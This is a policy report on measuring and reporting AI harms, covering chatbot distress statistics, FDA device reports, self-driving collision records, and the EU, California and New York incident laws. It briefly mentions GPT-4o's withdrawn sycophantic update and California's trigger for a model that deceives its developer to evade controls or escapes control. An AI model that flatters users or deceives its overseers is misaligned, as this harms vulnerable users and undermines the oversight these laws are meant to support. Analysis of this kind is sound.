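OpenAI has much larger numbers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of trouble in a given week, and The Decoder worked out what the shares meant for the roughly 800 million people who were using ChatGPT each week that October:

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
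|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that small changes in method could greatly alter the figures. Its software can't find most of the real cases without also raising some false alarms. Suppose that 0.05 per cent of users really discuss suicidal plans, and that the software finds 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. It would flag about 0.145 per cent of all users, close to the published share, and more than two-thirds of those flags would be wrong. OpenAI gave no error rates with its estimates, so outsiders can't tell how far this invented example is from the truth.

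Even perfect figures would count people in distress, whatever had caused it. Some of them may have been getting useful help.

### The background rate of suicide

The same difficulty affects deaths. According to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), a summary by the International Association for Suicide Prevention, 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021. That is 8.9 per 100,000 after adjustment for age. If a billion people use chatbots and their risk is the same as everyone else's, the number who will die by suicide in an average week is:

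1,000,000,000 × (8.9 ÷ 100,000) ÷ 52 ≈ 1,700

These deaths would occur among users even if chatbots influenced no one. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* suggests there may be more than 20 attempts for each death, which would mean over 34,000 attempts a week among the same people.

Many people who are thinking of suicide look for someone to talk to, and some will choose a chatbot. If one in ten of the 1,700 had done so, about 170 families a week could find a distressing transcript on a relative's phone. Some of those transcripts might contain terrible replies. Neither 170 such cases nor the 36 that Chung and colleagues found would show that chatbots had increased the number of deaths.

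It would not show that they were safe either. If chatbots raised their users' risk by 5 per cent, they would cause about 86 additional deaths a week, or 4,450 a year, on top of the 89,000 that would have happened anyway. The main obstacle to detecting such an increase, more than chance variation, is that nobody knows the users' background rate to within 5 per cent. Chatbot users are not representative of the world's population, and suicide rates differ greatly by age, sex and country. Chatbots could also prevent some suicides, which would produce no reports.

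A single case can still reveal a fault in the product. If a chatbot gave a suicidal person instructions, its developer should fix the model without waiting for statistics, because no acceptable model would do that. The background rate of suicide matters when the claim is that using chatbots makes suicide more common.

### Comparisons that would be informative

The most useful comparison would be between similar people using different versions of the same chatbot. Developers already do this in A/B tests, where they randomly choose who gets an update. In April 2025 OpenAI compared how much the two groups liked the answers. It could also compare how often their conversations contained signs of delusions or suicidal plans. Random assignment should give both groups the same background rate of these signs, so OpenAI wouldn't need to know that rate to compare them.

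The number of users required depends on how common the outcome is. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent increase within a week, by the usual formula:

users in each group ≈ 1,650 ÷ weekly rate of the outcome

| Outcome | Weekly rate | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal planning in conversations | 0.15% | 1.1 million |
| Deaths by suicide | 0.00017% | 960 million |

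A developer with 500 million users can easily assign 1.1 million of them to each of two groups. But to study deaths this way, it would have to follow about 18 million people in each group for a year, and no version stays unchanged that long. Tests before release would therefore have to rely on signs of harm in conversations.

Those signs can mislead, because a warmer model might lead people to confide more, and the software would then detect more suicidal thoughts even if no more people had them. Developers would also need clinicians to judge whether the replies had made matters better or worse. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists compare more than 1,800 responses from different models. The experts agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time, which is enough to detect a large difference between versions but perhaps not a subtle one.

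Studying deaths would require another method. With legal permission, researchers could compare how people who died by suicide had used chatbots in the preceding months with how living people of the same age, sex, country and psychiatric history had used them. They would have to separate the effect of the chatbot from the distress that led people to it. One way would be to look at the dates on which different countries received a major update, since OpenAI's release dates don't depend on how distressed a user is.

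Withdrawing an update provides another way to check whether it caused harm, much as if every patient stopped taking a medicine on the same day. If signs of delusions in conversations fell within days of the rollback, that would be good evidence that the update had contributed to them. A fall in public complaints would be weaker evidence, because people stop posting about a problem once it is no longer in the news.

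### How a chatbot differs from a drug

A report about a chatbot is of little use unless the developer can tell which version the person was using, because the chatbot can change while reports are still coming in. Rofecoxib was the same chemical when Merck withdrew it as when it went on sale, but OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT in the model's first year, about one every ten weeks. It can also change the system prompt overnight. VAERS took about six months to collect its first ten reports of bowel obstruction after RotaShield, and a chatbot might go through two or three major versions in that time.

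A dose is also hard to define for a chatbot. One person may spend an hour a day on spreadsheets while another spends an hour discussing voices that nobody else can hear. ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations, and OpenAI found that this sometimes made sycophancy worse, so two people may get different behaviour from the same version. The number of users or messages is therefore a poor measure of exposure. The number of long conversations about personal problems would be a better measure for delusions, but a worse one for mistakes about drug doses.

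A chatbot is easier to withdraw than a drug because the developer can replace it everywhere within a day or so, without users having to return anything or read a warning. A regulator might therefore accept weaker evidence for withdrawing an update than for withdrawing a drug, especially if the previous version is still available and was reasonably safe.

Withdrawing a model can also hurt people. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, posts on ChatGPT's Reddit forum rose to several times their usual number. Dai and colleagues counted 1,332 complaints in the first week, at least 30 per cent of which involved emotional support or attachment. OpenAI's researchers had estimated that such uses made up about 2 per cent of messages. Diel and colleagues summarise interviews with 58 users of Soulmate, a companion chatbot, some of whom likened its closure to a death. Patients similarly have to reduce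 some medicines gradually because stopping suddenly can harm them. Restoring last week's version of a model is unlikely to cause much grief, but removing one that people have confided in for a year needs more care.

### Searching the transcripts

The companies that run the most popular chatbots hold transcripts of the conversations. Software can search these transcripts whether or not anyone suspects harm, as researchers searched health records for heart attacks among patients who took rofecoxib. It can also count the conversations.

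Anthropic built a system called Clio for this kind of work. As Dai and colleagues describe it, software groups similar conversations, and Claude then labels each group. Analysts do not have to decide beforehand what to look for, so they may find uses of Claude that nobody expected. For OpenAI's estimates of distress, experts first defined the signs, and software then searched for them. This lets the company track problems over time, but only those that somebody has already defined.

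Harm may also build up over many messages that each look innocent. OpenAI has begun to give ChatGPT short safety summaries so that it can detect a risk of self-harm or violence that becomes clear only gradually. Similar summaries could help analysts find cases like those on Reddit, in which delusions grew over weeks.

Transcripts usually don't show what happened to the user afterward. When a troubled user stops writing, that person may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died. Relatives often know, and many would be willing to report it. Transcripts and relatives' reports would work best together. For example, a mother's report of her son's breakdown could lead analysts to his conversations, with permission, and then to other conversations that followed the same course.

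Privacy is a serious objection to this approach. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, point out that the main US health privacy law generally covers medical providers, insurers and their contractors, so it leaves out many conversations with chatbots. People may assume that a sympathetic chatbot must keep what they say confidential, as a doctor must. If they learn that software is searching their conversations for signs of madness or suicide, some will stop confiding in it, including some who have nobody else to tell.

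The objection is weaker for a monthly count of conversations that show signs of delusions, separated by model version. Such counts reveal almost nothing about any individual, and much of the benefit would come from them. Linking a named person's conversations to a death certificate reveals a great deal, and should require the family's consent or an ethics board's approval.

The developer's conflict of interest is harder to deal with, because a company that searches thoroughly may find evidence that its product has hurt people, and lawyers can then demand that evidence. OpenAI says a court has combined mental health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intend to file more. Its disclosure of the weekly shares was therefore a real concession. But OpenAI chose the definitions, ran the software and decided when to publish, and it has said later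 figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

An outside monitor would have less reason to ignore problems, but it would lack the data and might not last. Dai and colleagues mention several such projects that relied on grants, and one that has already disappeared.

A compromise could be modeled on Sentinel, the FDA's network for searching insurers' records. The developer would keep the transcripts, while an independent body decided what to count and received only the totals. The independent body could test the developer's search software by adding invented conversations with known signs of delusion and checking how many the software found. This would need a law or a contract, because a company facing lawsuits is unlikely to volunteer. It also would not cover models that people download and run on their own computers. No company holds those transcripts, so reports from users and their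 families may be the only evidence of harm.

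## Medical devices and self-driving cars: where AI harms must already be reported

Chatbot companies have so far been largely free to choose whether to count the harm their products do and whether to tell anyone. The law requires reporting for two other kinds of AI product. Makers of medical devices sold in the United States must tell the FDA about injuries and dangerous malfunctions, and companies testing self-driving cars in California must tell the state about collisions and how many miles the cars drove. The FDA has no comparable figure for device use, which severely limits what anyone can learn from its reports.

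### How the FDA hears about faulty devices

The device rules date from 1995, and the system was built for hardware such as stents and artificial hips. A manufacturer must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). According to the FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices Under Emergency Use Authorization (EUA)*, the manufacturer has 30 calendar days after learning of the event, or five if it must act urgently to protect the public. Importers and hospitals also have reporting duties, while doctors may report voluntarily. The reports go into a public database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

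In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for the reports it receives on all the products it regulates, about six million reports a year, and planned to move device reports from MAUDE into it by the end of May. MAUDE was apparently still in use that summer, since The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) describes it as updated monthly. The new system should publish reports faster, but the law firm Morgan Lewis' commentary *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that it does not change what companies must submit.

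These reports matter for AI devices because so little testing on patients happens before they go on sale. The FDA's list contained 1,614 AI-enabled devices in 2026, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. When the list contained 1,357, Lunde (2026) found only three that researchers had evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions, as reported in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Most AI devices reach the market after their makers show they are equivalent to a device already on sale.

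### What the reports contain

Few AI devices have generated any reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found reports on 36 of 691 devices, and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found them on 52 of 903.

Babic and colleagues matched 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 with AI devices. Two products accounted for 594 of them (63 per cent): bioMérieux's system for identifying microbes in laboratory samples, and a blood sugar monitor that DarioHealth sells directly to consumers. They also write that fewer than five devices account for over 98 per cent of the reports, but the four most-reported types of product in their table account for 82 per cent.

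These two products are not necessarily the most dangerous, since more people may use them or their makers may report more conscientiously. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts, which could kill someone. Some failures produce no reports. Babic and colleagues imagine a triage tool that doctors find useless and ignore without thinking to complain.

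The reports also leave out a lot, and those on AI devices leave out more than most:

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The first gap is particularly damaging for AI because an algorithm that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients. Manufacturers sometimes asked users for the missing details, but the users would not answer.

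Completed fields can also mislead. Both events classified as deaths involved users of the blood sugar monitor, and neither family's account suggested that the monitor was to blame. Another report recorded an injury after a heart test wrongly cleared a patient who later had serious chest pain. The company investigated and attributed the mistake to a human analyst, not the software.

Even so, reports are a useful sign that a device may be faulty. Lin and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 39 per cent of the devices with reports and only 4 per cent of those without. But of the 43 recalled devices that Ren and colleagues identified, 29 had no report in MAUDE, and 22 of those also had no safety notice from any of 18 European countries. The researchers matched devices by name and may have missed some links, but companies often seem to discover serious faults by other means.

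A legal duty to report does not guarantee that companies comply. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study of devices of all kinds, which found that the FDA had let some companies send incomplete, inaccurate and late information. The researchers estimated that this led to an undercount of at least 12,000 events.

### A decline that the form cannot record

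An algorithm can perform worse without malfunctioning if a hospital's patients change, or if the link between symptoms and disease differs from the one in its training data. Engineers call this drift. Babic and colleagues conclude that manufacturers currently have no way to report drift to the FDA, because it does not count as an adverse event.

Suppose a program for finding tumours on scans misses 10 per cent of them when new and 20 per cent three years later. A doctor who discovers a missed tumour cannot tell whether the program would always have missed it, and may reasonably attribute the mistake to the error rate in the manual. In a similar example from Babic and colleagues, a device estimates an 80 per cent chance of disease for each of 100 patients, but only 30 have it. The device is badly wrong, but no single patient's result proves it.

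Researchers usually find drift by measuring performance across many patients. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a study in which a model used throughout the US Veterans Health Administration produced more false positives over time. It also cites a finding that 45 per cent of AI devices in radiology had received software updates. Updates make it harder to know which version a report is about unless somebody records it.

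Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to a device's training data or conditions of use, and check whether the device still treats similar patients alike. This would help only with changes the manufacturer knows about. Hospitals are better placed to notice other changes because they learn what happened to the patients. ECRI, a non-profit, is looking for American hospitals to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in use, and says it will work with the FDA, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

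### A hundred reports and no count of operations

MAUDE's other major weakness is that it does not show how often people use a device. A Reuters investigation, carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), gives the troubling example of the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about the system in its first three years or so on the market. The maker added machine learning in 2021, and the FDA has since received at least 100 reports.

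Two patients who had strokes after their operations are suing. The system's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong.

The number of reports per year rose roughly ninefold. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, that would explain the whole increase. If they used it only twice as often, each operation became more than four times as likely to produce a report. The reports do not include the number of operations, so they do not show how much of the increase came from greater use.

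Reports on AI medical devices usually don't show whether the AI was at fault. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports on AI devices on the FDA's list between 2021 and October 2025, according to Tuoi Tre News, and at least 115 of them mention software, algorithms or programming. In about a quarter of the listed devices, the AI works inside a scanner or similar machine, where it may sharpen the picture or position the patient. A doctor who sees a poor image is unlikely to know which part of the machine caused the problem.

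### California's collisions and what the news made of them

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. They must also report each year how many miles the cars drove autonomously, or face penalties. These records make it possible to check news coverage, a source people use for most other AI harms.

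Abraham, Chen and colleagues made that check in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (April 2026). They took 75 incidents involving self-driving cars from the AI Incident Database, which collects news stories about AI failures. The incidents ran from July 2014 to February 2025 and had 565 reports between them, with an average delay of 170 days. They then compared the monthly counts with the DMV's from 2019 onwards.

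| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between the monthly counts (1 would be perfect) | 0.12 |
| Best correlation after shifting one series by up to six months | 0.20, not statistically significant |
| Months that software put in the same phase of risk | 15%, against 10% expected by chance |
| Turning points | 3 in the news series, 5 in the DMV's, 2 in common |

The news series was almost useless as a guide to the official one. It contained no incidents in more than half of the months, even though the DMV received collision reports in those months. Allowing for late reporting barely improved the match between the two series.

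Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, because the DMV counts minor scrapes and journalists mostly write about dramatic accidents. The comparison treats all collisions alike, so news coverage may track the serious ones better than these figures suggest. But readers would have learned very little from the newspapers about whether collisions were becoming more common.

### Phases, and who should declare them

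During an epidemic, health agencies rarely know exactly how many people are infected. They often declare a phase instead, such as acceleration or decline, and choose their response accordingly. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for AI incidents:

| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, which does not prove that none has happened |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and very uncommon for the amount of use |
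| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents are growing faster than use |
| Endemic, unmitigated | Incidents are steady at a high rate, and safeguards have made little difference |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but safeguards have made them less frequent and less severe |
| Rare, mitigated | Safeguards work, and incidents are few and minor |

A government might only monitor a rare harm, but send investigators when a harm is growing quickly or has become endemic without effective safeguards.

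The researchers first had software assign the phases based on the level of incidents and the recent trend, but it did badly with so little data. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month after 2018, so a single extra news story could turn a flat trend into "rapid expansion". In February 2025, the last month studied, the software put self-driving cars in that phase, while a forecast from the same series showed them returning to "endemic, mitigated".

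Abraham and colleagues therefore want experts to declare the phases, with the software's output as one piece of evidence. They tried this themselves without using the DMV's figures. They read the incident reports, excluding those on Teslas because a human was supervising those cars. They identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's departure after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Two of the three matched important changes in the official record.

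This is a sensible way to use poor data, but the trial was easy. The researchers already knew the industry's history, and they were not an independent panel. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven. An expert who assumes this can notice that more cars are on the road, but not that the cars have become more dangerous. The researchers acknowledge that their reasoning found changes in deployment rather than in risk.

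### Deepfakes, where exposure is a guess

Journalists and the public want firm conclusions about AI harms even when the data are weak. In early 2026 a blog post from the AI Incident Database called fraud using deepfakes (realistic but fake audio, pictures or video) a "default business model". Four days later the Guardian reported the growth of such fraud as a study's finding.

Abraham and colleagues examined 296 deepfake incidents from the same database. Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make, so in place of mileage they used the stars (a kind of bookmark) that programmers had given eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub, halving each star's weight every two years. They also adjusted for how often people searched Google for the word "deepfake". The adjusted risk jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of the study. The raw number of incidents did not surge until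 2023.

The result held when the researchers made the stars lose weight faster. This does not show that stars measure use well, because a programmer can star a tool and never run it, and a fraudster can make thousands of fakes with a paid service that has no stars. The researchers accept that their phases describe reporting relative to the tools available, not the true risk per use.

Their choice of phase also depended on judgement. Under the original six-phase rules, the software classed deepfakes as "endemic, mitigated" from March 2022. The researchers overruled this and called them unmitigated, because they knew of no measure shown to have reduced the risk at a structural level. They were probably right, but they had to reverse the software's result on whether the risk had been mitigated, which is what governments would most want to know.

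Governments would also struggle to act on the answer. When an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, Uber suspended its programme at once and state regulators investigated. By contrast, people had copied the deepfake tools thousands of times before any authority took an interest, and nobody can withdraw those copies.

### When incidents double and use triples

Suppose that a fleet of self-driving cars has 40 collisions in 10 million miles one year, and 80 collisions in 30 million miles the next:

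first year: 40 ÷ 10 = 4.0 collisions per million miles

second year: 80 ÷ 30 ≈ 2.7 collisions per million miles

Collisions have doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third. Mengesha and colleagues sort AI harms by whether exposure and harm per use are rising or falling, and they would call this case "mitigating". Twice as many people may still have been hurt, so the city has reason to care about both the number of collisions and the rate.

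Without mileage records, an analyst would have to guess how much use had grown:

| Growth in use | Change in the collision rate if collisions double |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Up 33% |
| 2 times | None |
| 3 times | Down 33% |
| 4 times | Down 50% |

A modest error in the guess can make a safer product look more dangerous. Even with real mileage, the results can still be inconclusive. When Abraham and colleagues divided incidents by miles driven in California between December 2020 and November 2024, the rate appeared to fall while the number of incidents stayed flat. This is weak evidence that the cars became safer, because with so few incidents, random variation alone would produce a trend at least that strong about 27 per cent of the time.

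Comparisons based on many more miles can be much more conclusive. Waymo's own published comparisons with human drivers cover more than 100 million driverless miles. If human drivers had one injury crash per million miles, they would have 100 over that distance. If a self-driving fleet had only 20, chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

We can infer far less about deaths from the same distance. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would still have about a 37 per cent chance of having none over that distance.

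Waymo produces its own comparisons and has an obvious interest in the results. The choice of human drivers matters most, because a car that works on city streets in good weather should be compared with people driving in the same conditions. But outsiders can use the available figures to dispute that choice, and can compare the company's account of its Californian collisions with the DMV's, while nobody can make similar checks for TruDi.

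### What general-purpose AI would need

Self-driving car crashes can be counted per mile, but a general-purpose AI system has no obvious equivalent unit, and the choice of unit can determine whether the rate of harm rises or falls. Suppose that cases of a chatbot encouraging delusions double in a year. Over the same year, messages triple, mainly because people have started using the chatbot for office work, while long conversations about personal problems increase by only 20 per cent. The rate of cases then falls per message but rises per long personal conversation.

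| Unit of exposure | Growth in exposure | Change in the rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 3 times | Down 33% |
| Long personal conversations | 1.2 times | Up 67% |

A company free to choose would publish the first figure. Regulators, developers and researchers therefore need to agree on a unit for each harm before the results are known. Mengesha and colleagues suggest making the choice explicit with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. In their study of self-harm, the unit was a conversation in which an American user sought support about suicidal thoughts. For an AI agent that runs commands on other people's computers, a task or an hour of unsupervised work would make more sense.

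The other requirement is a duty to disclose the figures. Without them, analysts must guess, and Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a hundredfold. Companies that run chatbots could narrow many of those ranges with little effort, since they already hold the records. Publishing totals would give competitors some information, which is a reason to apply the rule equally to every large developer, as California's mileage rule applies to every company that tests cars there.

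Such a rule would still leave out models that people download and run themselves. Hosting sites can count downloads, but not how many questions each copy answers, which may be none or a million a day. For those models, as for deepfakes, experts will have to judge the risk without a reliable rate.

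## What lawmakers have chosen in Europe, California and New York

The European Union, California and New York have each adopted rules that require companies building general-purpose AI to report serious incidents, but none requires usage figures with the reports. These rules require less of AI companies than California requires of companies that test self-driving cars. In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with a reporting duty specific to AI.

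### Two duties in Europe, one of them on hold

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that this definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and leaves out near misses.

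Article 73 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. The supplier must report an incident to a national authority once it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It has at most two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure, ten if someone died, and 15 in other cases. An organisation that only uses the system must tell the supplier and the authority.

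This duty has little practical effect yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to delay the high-risk rules. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it will probably bind nobody until those sections apply, because they determine which systems count as high-risk.

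Article 55 has applied since August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. The deadlines match those of Article 73, and the code adds a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights.

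### California's four triggers, and New York's copy

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
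4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

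If a foreign government copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the first trigger would require the developer to tell California only if somebody was hurt. The law's whistleblower section uses a wider definition that also counts damage to property, but that definition does not govern what companies must report.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the State Senate, went further. It covered certain incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so it would have caught some near misses. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that it also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version adopts California's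 four triggers and much lower penalties, but keeps a shorter deadline.

| | EU, general-purpose models | EU, high-risk systems | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2025 | Probably December 2027 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same as California |
| Who must report | Developers of models with systemic risk | Suppliers; users of the system must also give notice | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California |
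| Who else may act | Companies that build on the model may complain of a breach of the Act | Anyone may complain of a breach of the Act | Anyone may report a critical safety incident | Same as California |
| Deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 2, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Confidentiality | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Authorities must protect trade secrets | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests |
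| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Set by each member state | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer has 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it cannot delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation. California's 15 days start with "discovering" the incident, and a company could argue about when that happened.

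The American penalties are small. California can fine only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is always less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Smaller developers of very large models must also report, but neither state's law sets a penalty if they don't.

### What the public has seen

California has opened its reporting system, a portal run by the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* directs developers and members of the public to the portal, where they can file reports confidentially. By early December 2026, neither California nor the EU appeared to have published any incident reports, and New York's reporting duty had not begun.

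The office must produce an annual summary from January 2027, but Californians will see little even then because it will contain only anonymised, combined information. New York's equivalent will follow in 2028. NASA can publish detailed accounts without names because any of thousands of pilots might have written them. But only a few companies train models of this size, so a useful description of an incident would often reveal which company was involved, and officials may respond by publishing very little.

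The EU has no duty to publish either. Mengesha and colleagues add that the reports under its two articles go to different authorities, which need not combine them. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI submitted although the Act may not have required it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A regulator can learn about events below the legal threshold by asking, but only if it has already heard that something happened.

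### A thinner version of the nuclear rules

All these duties resemble those for nuclear reactors in that a small number of known companies must report severe, discrete events to an authority by a deadline. But nuclear operators must also report near misses. In the two American laws, only the trigger for deceptive models covers anything similar.

American nuclear operators must also explain far more in their written reports than AI developers do. California's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. These details may be enough to alert an official, but another developer could learn little from them. Reports under the European code cover more, including a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses, but developers report those near misses only after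 a serious incident.

California and New York have one reporting requirement that applies even without a triggering event. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before outsiders can try it.

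Outsiders have a minor role. Members of the public in California and New York may report critical safety incidents, but officials must review only the reports from developers and "may" review the rest. A user would rarely know that a model had deceived its developer or that someone had stolen its weights. Employees might know, and California forbids developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing these risks if they warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. New York's act has no comparable protection.

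Developers' own monitoring can miss many problems, which makes relying on them a greater concern. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents. Those were failures in running the service, which software should detect more easily than a gradual change in how a chatbot treats lonely people.

The EU comes somewhat closer to drug regulation because the Act and the code also require developers to collect and analyse data on how their systems behave in use. But neither sets a method for the analysis, as Mengesha and colleagues note, so two companies could study the same harm in ways that nobody can compare.

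### Software disclosure becomes a legal duty

Europe has gone further with software flaws. Since 11 September 2026 the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other protection becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must also tell affected users how to protect themselves. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

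This turns part of coordinated vulnerability disclosure into law, with the national team as coordinator. The team normally passes the warning to other countries where the product is sold, but it can delay this for security reasons, much as finders and manufacturers agree on an embargo. Anyone may also report a vulnerability or near miss voluntarily. From December 2027, manufacturers must have their own disclosure policy and an address for receiving reports.

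The duty to report begins when attackers exploit a flaw, not when someone finds it. In August 2026 PHP's developers had proof that an attack was possible but no sign that anyone had carried one out. A rule like this would not have interfered with their embargo, and evidence of successful attacks in October would have triggered the duty to report. This threshold seems sensible because it lets governments avoid holding a list of every unfixed flaw, which FLARE-AI also avoids.

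For AI, the Cyber Resilience Act helps most with ordinary security holes, such as one that lets an attacker take over an AI agent installed on a customer's computer. It does not cover flattery or bias. It applies to products, not stand-alone online services, so it may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website.

### The case for compulsory and voluntary reports

California's law grew out of a broader proposal. After vetoing an earlier AI safety bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to study how the state should govern advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from that request, recommended adverse event reporting. Gailmard and Spence helped write the report and made a similar case in a separate paper that year, so the two works are not independent endorsements.

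Both start from the observation that regulators cannot list every harm in advance. If regulators define reportable events by results, such as deaths or financial losses, they can learn of a danger without having predicted how it would arise. Unlike licences and audits, reporting costs companies money only when something goes wrong. Companies can also learn from faults in each other's models. The government may not need new powers, since an agency that already regulates cars or medicines can act on a report about an AI product in its field.

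Both works recommend requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events and accepting voluntary reports of other harms from users and companies that build on the models. Agencies would add to the compulsory list as they learned from the reports. Gailmard and colleagues point to California's data breach law, which legislators have amended several times to cover new kinds of sensitive information, such as biometric data.

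California adopted the first tier and very little of the second. Its public portal accepts only the four kinds of critical incident that developers must report, so the form has no category for someone whose relative developed delusions after weeks of using a chatbot. The law also requires an annual review of which models and companies it should cover, but not of which incidents they should report. New York's office, by contrast, can recommend changes to that state's law and consider additional reporting rules.

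In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues propose that a developer could be exempt from compulsory reporting if it tests a model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. This looks unwise, because reports are most useful for finding what the tests missed, and the exemption would remove them where a company was most confident in its tests. OpenAI ran four kinds of check on its April 2025 update and still released a version that it had to withdraw within days.

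### Flooding, lawsuits and weak agencies

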